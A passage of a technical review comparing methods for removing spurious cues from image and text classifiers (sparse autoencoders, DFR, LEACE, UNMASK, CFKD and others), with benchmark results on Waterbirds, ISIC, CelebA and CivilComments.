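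One of the two datasets, ISIC, contains photos of skin tumors. Half of the benign tumors appear with colored bandages, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do, so a classifier may treat a bandage as a sign that a tumor is benign. The other dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

Both comparison methods retrain on balanced sets, one of them changing only the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the better of these two methods in the "retraining" columns. The numbers 25 and 200 are labeled images per group:

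| Data and network | Unmodified | SAE, 25 | Retraining, 25 | SAE, 200 | Retraining, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 27.7 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |

The SAE helped most on ResNet50 when there were few labels. With the SAE and only 50 labeled images from a single class, 25 with the cue and 25 without, ResNet50 reached 74.3% on ISIC and 81.8% on Waterbirds. Labels from a single class are easier to collect because no one needs to find the rare malignant tumors with bandages. On AlexNet, an older network, retraining did better than the SAE on Waterbirds at both label counts, and on ISIC once there were enough labels.

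The SAE method probably needs few labels because it uses them only to rank latents, while retraining has to fit many weights to the same images. But an SAE may not be necessary, because the same labels would be enough to project out the difference in average activations. Ahsan and colleagues didn't test this alternative. They expect that ablating the network's own neurons would badly damage its performance, but they report no figures. Discarding the reconstruction error, as their method does, may also account for some of the effect.

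The choice of 1% doesn't seem to be critical. For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply as the first latents were ablated and stayed level until more than 70% had been removed. This makes the method easy to tune, but it also means most of the dictionary contributed little to these classifications.

### CLIP on Waterbirds and CelebA

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used confound labels twice, first to select latents whose average activation was higher by some threshold on images with the cue, and then to choose that threshold based on accuracy for each group in a labeled validation set. Under a strict rule, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to four points.

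CLIP had no training on these tasks and classified each image by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. Its bias therefore came from its original training. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the task was to identify gender and the cue was blond hair. These are the worst-group accuracies at the best layer, in percent:

| Dataset and rule | Unmodified | SAE latents | Neurons | Random latents |
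|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8 | 86.7 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4 | 36.6 | 22.4 | 22.6 |

The strict gains are very small. The CelebA accuracies change in steps of 0.56 points, which implies 180 images in the worst group, so the improvement is six images. Even the best Waterbirds result is worse than guessing. The latents also had more chances than the neurons to score well, because Joseph and colleagues tried several SAEs at most layers and reported the best. But random latents had the same number of chances and barely changed the results, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the relaxed gains.

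Joseph and colleagues got better results for a cue that they could produce themselves. Writing "tiger" on a photo of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. They added words to ordinary photos and compared the activations with those for the originals, which gave them exact confound labels with almost no effort. Ablating 495 of 49,152 latents raised accuracy on three sets of such photos from 66%, 63% and 54% to 72%, 67% and 79%, and lowered accuracy on normal photos by 0.7 points. An existing defense that adds a trained token to the class description reached 73%, 66% and 83%, which is about the same on the first two sets and better on the third. Using both methods gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

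*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later used only the SAE's encoder to remove bias from models like CLIP, and reported state-of-the-art results on CelebA and another face dataset.

### Choosing latents by name

The closest equivalent of SHIFT for images comes from *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024). It uses Waterbirds-100, where every waterbird in the training images is on water and every landbird is on land, so, as in the biographies, no training example breaks the pattern.

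CLIP makes it easy to name latents because it represents images and words in the same space. Rao and colleagues compared each latent's direction with CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words and named the latent after the closest word. They then trained a linear classifier on the latents and kept only the five with the largest weights for each class. For landbirds, these were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". For waterbirds, they were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Finally, they removed all but the five latents named after birds, without using confound labels to choose them.

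| Test group | All ten latents (%) | Bird latents only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6 | 96.8 |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3 | 91.4 |

This is a substantial improvement for a few minutes of reading. The researchers chose what to keep, so they didn't have to work out what "clic" meant. But accuracy still differs by about 20 points between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Rao and colleagues warn that latents can inherit CLIP's associations. For example, a "plane" latent is active on an airport terminal. A "gull" latent could similarly respond to the sea.

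The names come from CLIP's text vectors, so concept bottleneck probing with hand-picked bird words would be simpler. The paper doesn't test this on Waterbirds-100, but it makes a related comparison on photos of scenes with known attributes. The score is the number of attributes in both the predicted and true lists, as a share of all attributes in either list. Comparing photos directly with CLIP's word vectors scored 22.0%, and using SAE latents scored 18.3%. The SAE was therefore less accurate at detecting cues that someone can name, but it can also suggest names like "canoeing" that a person might not have thought of.

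*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports strong worst-group accuracy on features from CLIP and similar models without anyone specifying the bias.

### Reading a vision model's own neurons

People found unexpected cues in image datasets before they had SAEs for vision models. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) examined the neurons of an adversarially trained network, whose training images include small changes meant to fool it. This training tends to make neurons easier to interpret.

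Researchers selected the five neurons that contributed most to the classifier's score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. People looked at the images that activated each neuron most, with heatmaps showing the relevant regions, and decided whether the neuron detected the object itself or something irrelevant. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs to be spurious, affecting 357 classes. For example, one neuron that raised the score for "otter" responded to rippling water.

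The method also works on new datasets without repeating the adversarial training. Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained only a new linear layer, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, this revealed neurons that responded only to the background. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from brown, they found that a classifier may associate brown skin with brown hair. The benchmark's known cue was gender, and they believe they were the first to notice the skin-color cue. This is better evidence that a method can discover unknown cues than any of the SAE experiments on these two datasets, because the researchers in those experiments all knew the cue in advance.

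They also used the neurons to sort images. If $F_c$ is the set of spurious neurons for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class, the image's score is

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|F_c|}\sum_{i \in F_c}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}.$$

Images of otters in water score high, and images of otters on land score low. Wang and colleagues tested 89 models, and all were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-scoring images. The same classes tended to have the largest gaps across models, with an average correlation of 0.69, so a cue found with one readable network is likely to matter for other models trained on the same data.

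Retraining the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-scoring images from each affected class brought the gap below 5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images from the same classes didn't close the gap. No step required confound labels.

The ranking also exposed questionable labels. Models were 54.2 points less accurate on "car wheel" images when the spurious cue, a car body, was prominent, because they tended to predict "car". Many such images show two objects but have only one label. In the five classes where the cue hurt accuracy most, 80% of the highest-scoring images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-scoring ones.

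Reading a network's neurons works only if they are interpretable, and ordinary CLIP's mostly are not. In a survey by Rao and colleagues, 22 people found SAE latents considerably more consistent in meaning than CLIP's neurons. An SAE therefore lets people inspect the model they use instead of a specially trained substitute. The retraining step also needs some images without the cue. Waterbirds-100 has none in its training data, so sorting them would not produce a useful set for retraining. Removing the latents for "beach" and "forest" still helped.

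## Removing confounds without a sparse autoencoder

Researchers removed confounds from classifiers before SAEs for language models existed. The training data alone isn't always enough to determine which cue is intended, so their methods use extra information, and they differ mainly in what that information is.

### Why ambiguous data cannot settle the question

Suppose the training set contains only 500 female nurses and 500 male professors. A classifier could label every woman a nurse and every man a professor, or it could go by profession.

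| Group | Training examples | Gender rule | Profession rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 500 | correct | correct |
| Male professors | 500 | correct | correct |
| Male nurses | 0 | wrong | correct |
| Female professors | 0 | wrong | correct |

The training loss depends only on the first two rows, where the rules agree. If $a_i$ is the confound, $y_i$ is the label and $a_i = y_i$ for every training example, then for any function $f$

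$$\sum_i \ell(f(a_i), y_i) = \sum_i \ell(f(y_i), y_i).$$

More biographies of the same kind would add the same amount to both sides. There are also more than two candidates, since a classifier could label everyone in the two empty groups a nurse, or everyone a professor, with the same training loss.

Since the data doesn't determine which rule the classifier learns, the network's tendency to learn simple features often does, unless someone intervenes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* trained a network on 800 synthetic images whose class depends on the brightness of a small square. The brightness of the background matched the class in 98% of them. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 16 exceptions, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 1.8%. It had evidently learned to classify images by their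 background and memorized the exceptions.

Data from several sources can help, but only if the confound varies between them. A second website on which every nurse is also a woman would add nothing. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified statistical model. If the sources don't differ in how the confound relates to the intended features, those features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If they differ by an amount $\gamma$, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$ under certain conditions. Half as much variation requires four times as much data, so a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones.

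### Learning from a classifier's mistakes

If the confound doesn't match the label in a few training examples, a classifier that relies on the confound will tend to get those examples wrong. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method by Liu and colleagues, uses these mistakes in place of confound labels. It trains one classifier, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples that the first misclassified.

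The first classifier must stop training at the right time, because a large network eventually memorizes the exceptions and stops making mistakes. Researchers choose when to stop by checking worst-group accuracy on validation data with confound labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists Just Train Twice as a method that needs such labels for validation. Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds.

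Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the exceptions after training. The idea is that a network handles most examples with a shared rule but memorizes the exceptions individually, so its predictions on them are more fragile. Kumar blurred every training image in Waterbirds and flagged those whose predicted class changed. This requires two passes over the data but no confound labels.

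| Training group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test found 70% of the exceptions, but only 37% of the flagged images were exceptions. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally from all four sets. About half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, so waterbirds on land rose from 1.2% to about 13% of the images seen in training. With true confound labels, the share would be 25%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true labels.

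These results come from one dataset and a single training run. Blurring removes the fine details of the bird but preserves the color and rough layout of the background, so it may instead work because the network then relies on the background. If so, the test could fail for a confound that is a fine detail, such as a small watermark. Kumar did not test other perturbations or blur sizes.

Neither method can work on an ambiguous set, which has no exceptions to find. Very rare exceptions can also cause problems. Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of their tests on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not, because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the training examples.

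### Clustering the examples

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds the exceptions by their position in activation space. The method assumes that the network represents the confound more strongly than the intended feature, so that an exception lies closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of its own class.

Their theoretical model shows when this happens. Let the label $y$ and the confound $a$ each be 1 or −1, and let them agree with probability $\rho$. An example's representation is $x = (Ba,\, y,\, \delta)$, where $B$ is the confound's strength relative to the intended feature and $\delta$ is random noise. The average for class $y$ is $((2\rho-1)By,\; y,\; 0)$, and the other class has the opposite average. An example is closer to its own class when its inner product with that class's average is positive:

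$$(2\rho-1)B^2\,ay + 1 > 0.$$

This always holds when $a = y$, but fails when $a = -y$ if $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. The method can then separate the exceptions perfectly. $B$ only has to exceed 1.05 if the confound matches 95% of labels, but 2.24 if it matches 60%, so the method is likely to miss weak correlations.

After splitting a class in two, Li and colleagues average each part and take the midpoint of the two averages. For $y = 1$, the averages are $(B, 1, 0)$ and $(-B, 1, 0)$, so the confound cancels out and the midpoint is $(0, 1, 0)$. They learn to rescale the activations so that examples move toward these midpoints, then retrain the classifier's last layer. With stored activations, this takes 2 to 16 seconds.

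On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1%. On CivilComments it rose from 57.1% to 79.5%, compared with roughly 70% for methods that used confound labels. The method also improved a chest X-ray classifier from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for a method that used confound labels. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice, one of the methods they compare against, as needing no confound labels, but *Group-robust Sample Reweighting* reports the same scores for it and lists it as needing those labels for validation.

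If no example in a class is closer to another class, the method skips that class. On an ambiguous set, it would presumably skip both classes or split them by some unrelated difference.

Wrong labels are also a problem for all three methods. Like a real exception, a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird is often misclassified and lies closer to the other class. Confident learning would flag it as a label error, while these methods would treat it as a valuable exception and give it more weight. Someone has to look at the flagged examples to distinguish label errors from real exceptions.

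### Retraining and erasure with confound labels

When confound labels are available, the simplest approach is to balance the data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes equal numbers of examples from every group and retrains only the last layer. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) trains the whole network to minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

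An ambiguous set contains only two groups, so DFR can't build its balanced sample. Group DRO can compare only those two groups, and a classifier that relies on gender already fits both.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that DFR also struggles with several confounds at once. With two classes, one yes-or-no confound makes four groups and three make sixteen. The smallest group limits how many examples DFR can take from each of the others.

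Supervised erasure removes the confound from the activations instead. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the smallest change to the activations that removes their covariance with the confound:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x', a) = 0.$$

For a yes-or-no confound, this means examples with and without it have the same average activation, so no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess. But in an ambiguous set $a = y$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(x', y) = 0$ as well. Erasing gender would then also erase everything a linear probe could use to predict profession.

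Erasure can remove much of the intended signal even when a few examples break the correlation between the confound and the label. Suppose gender and profession lie along perpendicular directions, each with values of 1 and −1, and 98% of nurses are women and 98% of professors are men. The averages for women and men differ by 2 along the gender direction and by 1.92 along the profession direction. Projecting out this difference would remove almost as much of profession as of gender. The reproducibility study therefore recommends comparing examples within a single class. Female and male nurses differ by 2 along gender and by 0 along profession. This requires at least one class that contains both men and women.

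Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments show that erasure can greatly reduce accuracy. On MNLI, LEACE lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points. In another test, they used LEACE on a classifier of film reviews to erase patterns such as "terrible" and "excellent", which express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. On CivilComments, LEACE raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%, while DFR raised it to 71.8%.

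A researcher could get around the problem with ambiguous data by using the other 26 occupations in Bias in Bios, which also have gender labels. They could calculate the erasure on those biographies, apply it to the ambiguous set and then train the profession probe. Erasure would then draw on data from outside the ambiguous set, as SHIFT does with the Pile, but the researcher would have to know that gender was the confound.

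### When nobody has the labels

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested how much worse these methods perform when the confound labels are imperfect. It used nine versions of five image datasets, including photos of faces, microscope images of tumors and the synthetic squares. Most versions had only eight training images and two validation images in each small group.

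To get labels automatically, the researchers used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the classifier, then groups images with similar heatmaps. A group whose heatmaps highlight a watermark, for example, suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. In the worst case, only 20% of the images it assigned to a small group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers mostly drew the clusters by hand, and they doubt that someone who didn't know the confound could have obtained the same results. These are the average accuracies over the four groups, averaged again over the five versions:

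| Method | True confound labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Projecting out the confound | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Penalizing sensitivity to the confound | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 85.0% | 85.0% (uses no confound labels) |

DFR did poorly partly because of the study's design. DFR normally uses separate balanced data, but here it had to reuse training images, usually 32 in total. The network had often already memorized those images, so retraining on them changed little. On the ovarian follicle dataset, the only one with more exceptions, DFR came second when given true labels.

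The researchers also had trouble choosing between settings because each small group had only two validation images. On the follicle images, they chose a projection that scored 76.6% on the test data, although calculating the direction another way would have given 81.1%. People who use SHIFT without balanced data have a similar problem choosing settings.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent method. It trains an image generator and uses the generator to make small changes to each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the edit probably affected only a confound, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This can fill empty groups, and CFKD is the only method in the study that can be applied to data with such groups.

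However, the teacher provides a lot of information. In the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which the intended user wouldn't have. A human expert in its place would have to judge four edited images for every original, or 4,000 for most of these datasets. CFKD also failed completely on one version of the tumor images, and the researchers could not work out why. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

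Without an SAE, SpRAy found two patterns that would be useful leads for someone searching for unknown artifacts. In the tumor data, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared in only one class. In a set of celebrity photos, it grouped photos by background color instead of gender. The researchers counted both groupings as errors because they were looking for particular confounds.

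### Finding shortcuts in text with UNMASK

UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava) looks for text patterns that a short program can detect. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a one-line test. On MNLI, it proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty tests left 172, and the statistical checks described earlier and then a ranking reduced these to ten.

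UNMASK then tests whether a particular classifier uses each pattern. It first looks at examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label isn't the one associated with it. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on these examples, UNMASK runs a second test. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops reliably, the classifier depends on the pattern.

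BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. For example, removing the word overlap between two sentences lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 15 points. The pattern most strongly associated with a label (odds ratio 10) had no reliable effect on either model, but the test used only 27 edited examples and could have missed a small effect.

The second test shows that a classifier relies on a pattern, but not whether it should. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points, but insults are arguably what the label is meant to record. Six of the other patterns involved mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, which are much clearer confounds. UNMASK treated both kinds alike, so a person still has to decide which to remove.

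The tests also provide confound labels for DFR. Using these labels raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with human labels. A simpler search for words associated with each label, followed by the same statistical checks, reached 68.2%. With a different correction method, however, the word search did better than UNMASK, reaching 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

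The best correction method also depended on the task. HANS is a test designed to expose reliance on word overlap. A method that discounts what the patterns alone can predict raised BERT's score on it from 52.4% to 65.0%, but the same method was one of the weakest on CivilComments. A user without a balanced test set would struggle to know which method to choose.

UNMASK would miss the confound in the ambiguous biographies. By default, it discards patterns that cover more than 90% of a class, on the assumption that they define the class, and a pattern that matches "she" or "her" would probably cover nearly every nurse. Without this rule, the first test would still need female professors or male nurses, and DFR would still need examples from all four groups. The editing test would work, because GPT-4o could change the gender in a nurse's biography, and the classifier's answer would change.

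### After someone names the confound

Once a researcher suspects a confound, they can often label it with little effort. Ravuru and Srivastava asked language models whether ten surface patterns were present in short texts and compared the answers with those of exact programs. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was right 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% when a pattern combined several conditions. Programs are therefore better for cues they can check exactly, such as pronouns or final punctuation. A language model is more useful for properties like tone, which this experiment did not test.

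Labels alone don't help with an ambiguous set, but a language model can also write the missing examples. It could rewrite each example of a female nurse to describe a male nurse, and each example of a male professor to describe a female professor. The two empty groups would then have 500 examples each, and ordinary training would favor the profession rule.

In UNMASK, writing and checking about 1,500 successful edits to MNLI examples cost $7.12, or roughly half a cent each, counting an edit once for every pattern it removes. Biographies are longer, so editing them would cost more. A human reviewer checked a sample of 100 accepted edits from both tasks and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 no longer contained the pattern.

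Ravuru and Srivastava chose not to train on the edits because rewriting text can introduce artifacts. If all the male nurses' biographies are rewritten and all the female nurses' are original, a flexible classifier could treat the two kinds of text differently. Paraphrasing the original biographies with the language model too would reduce this risk. For images, *SAGE* (2026) generates a more balanced set of synthetic pictures, uses it for DFR, and reports better worst-group accuracy without a large loss in average accuracy.

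A language model can also guess the confound. *A^2* (2026) describes RoboShot, a method for models that compare images with text. A language model reads a description of the task and lists properties that are likely to be helpful or spurious. RoboShot then strengthens the helpful directions in the image's representation and suppresses the spurious ones. It needs no training examples, so ambiguous training data isn't a problem. But while the language model might guess from a task description that backgrounds are a problem for bird photos, it is unlikely to guess that AI-written texts in a particular dataset end in periods.

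### Asking for the intended label

For the biographies, an even simpler solution is to ask a language model whether each person is a nurse or a professor. Its answers could replace the classifier's, or they could label new biographies for training a classifier that takes less compute to run than the language model. The new biographies would have to include male nurses and female professors.

This works only if the input contains enough information and the language model has learned what the label means. The model couldn't determine a patient's later diagnosis from a scan that doesn't show the disease, or tell from a camera image whether someone has tampered with the camera. The case that motivated SHIFT is harder still, because neither people nor trusted models can reliably judge the behavior. A language model may also rely on the same confound, for instance by labeling any woman in a hospital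 a nurse. A small sample of counterexamples would be enough to check for this, but none may be available.

Even when direct labeling is possible, it doesn't show what the original classifier relied on. Auditing that classifier still requires latents, edited examples or another way to examine it.

### Comparing the methods

The table includes three methods from earlier sections: SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing, and GRASP, which finds a cue in the weight changes from a first fine-tuning run. "Extra labels" means anything beyond the ordinary task labels.

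| Method | What the user must know or assume | Extra labels | Computing cost | Works on an ambiguous set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Some examples break the pattern | Confound labels for validation | Two training runs | No |
| Blurring test | Exceptions are more fragile | None | Two training runs and two passes over the data | No |
| Clustering by class average | The confound is stronger than the intended feature | None | Seconds after ordinary training | No |
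| Group DRO | The confound | Confound labels for all training data | One long training run | No |
| DFR | The confound | Confound labels for a balanced sample | Retraining one layer | No |
| LEACE | The confound | Confound labels | One calculation on stored activations | Only with labels from other data |
| UNMASK with DFR | A short program can detect the cue | None | About $10 in language-model fees, plus retraining | No |
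| CFKD | How to recognize the intended class | Judgments of edited images | Training an image generator and making thousands of images | Yes |
| Rewriting by a language model | The confound | None | Roughly a cent per short text | Probably, but untested |
| RoboShot | A description of the task | None, not even task labels | A few projections | Yes, if the language model guesses the confound |
| Concept bottleneck probing | Words related to the intended label | None | Training a small probe | Yes |
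| GRASP | The cue dominates the weight change | None | Two fine-tuning runs | Yes, if the assumption holds |
| SHIFT | How to recognize relevant latents | Judgments of dozens of latents | Minutes with ready-made SAEs, otherwise about 12 hours of training per SAE | Yes |

Methods that need no knowledge of the confound mostly fail on ambiguous data. The methods that do work on such data usually rely on a person's understanding of the task, as SHIFT and concept bottleneck probing do. GRASP is the exception, but it relies instead on a strong assumption about the training data. SHIFT doesn't require its user to name the confound beforehand, but neither does CFKD, which works on images.

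Few experiments compare these methods with SAEs directly. The studies by Kumar, by Li and colleagues, and by Ravuru and Srivastava don't include an SAE, and neither does the reproducibility study. Joseph and colleagues had confound labels for Waterbirds and CelebA, so they could have tested DFR or LEACE, but they didn't.

Scores from separate papers can't replace a direct comparison of the methods. Kumar, Li and colleagues, and Ahsan and colleagues all used a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, but their uncorrected classifiers had worst-group accuracies of 57.3%, 72.6% and 67.9%, respectively. Baseline differences that large could easily hide a real difference between the methods.

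The ambiguous biographies would be good for comparing SHIFT directly with LEACE calculated on the other occupations, and with training on biographies rewritten by a language model. SHIFT with retraining is already nearly as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, so the alternatives have little room to be more accurate. They might match SHIFT's accuracy with less work, at least when the user already suspects that gender is the confound. For an unfamiliar confound, the comparison should also include UNMASK's editing test and, for images, SpRAy.
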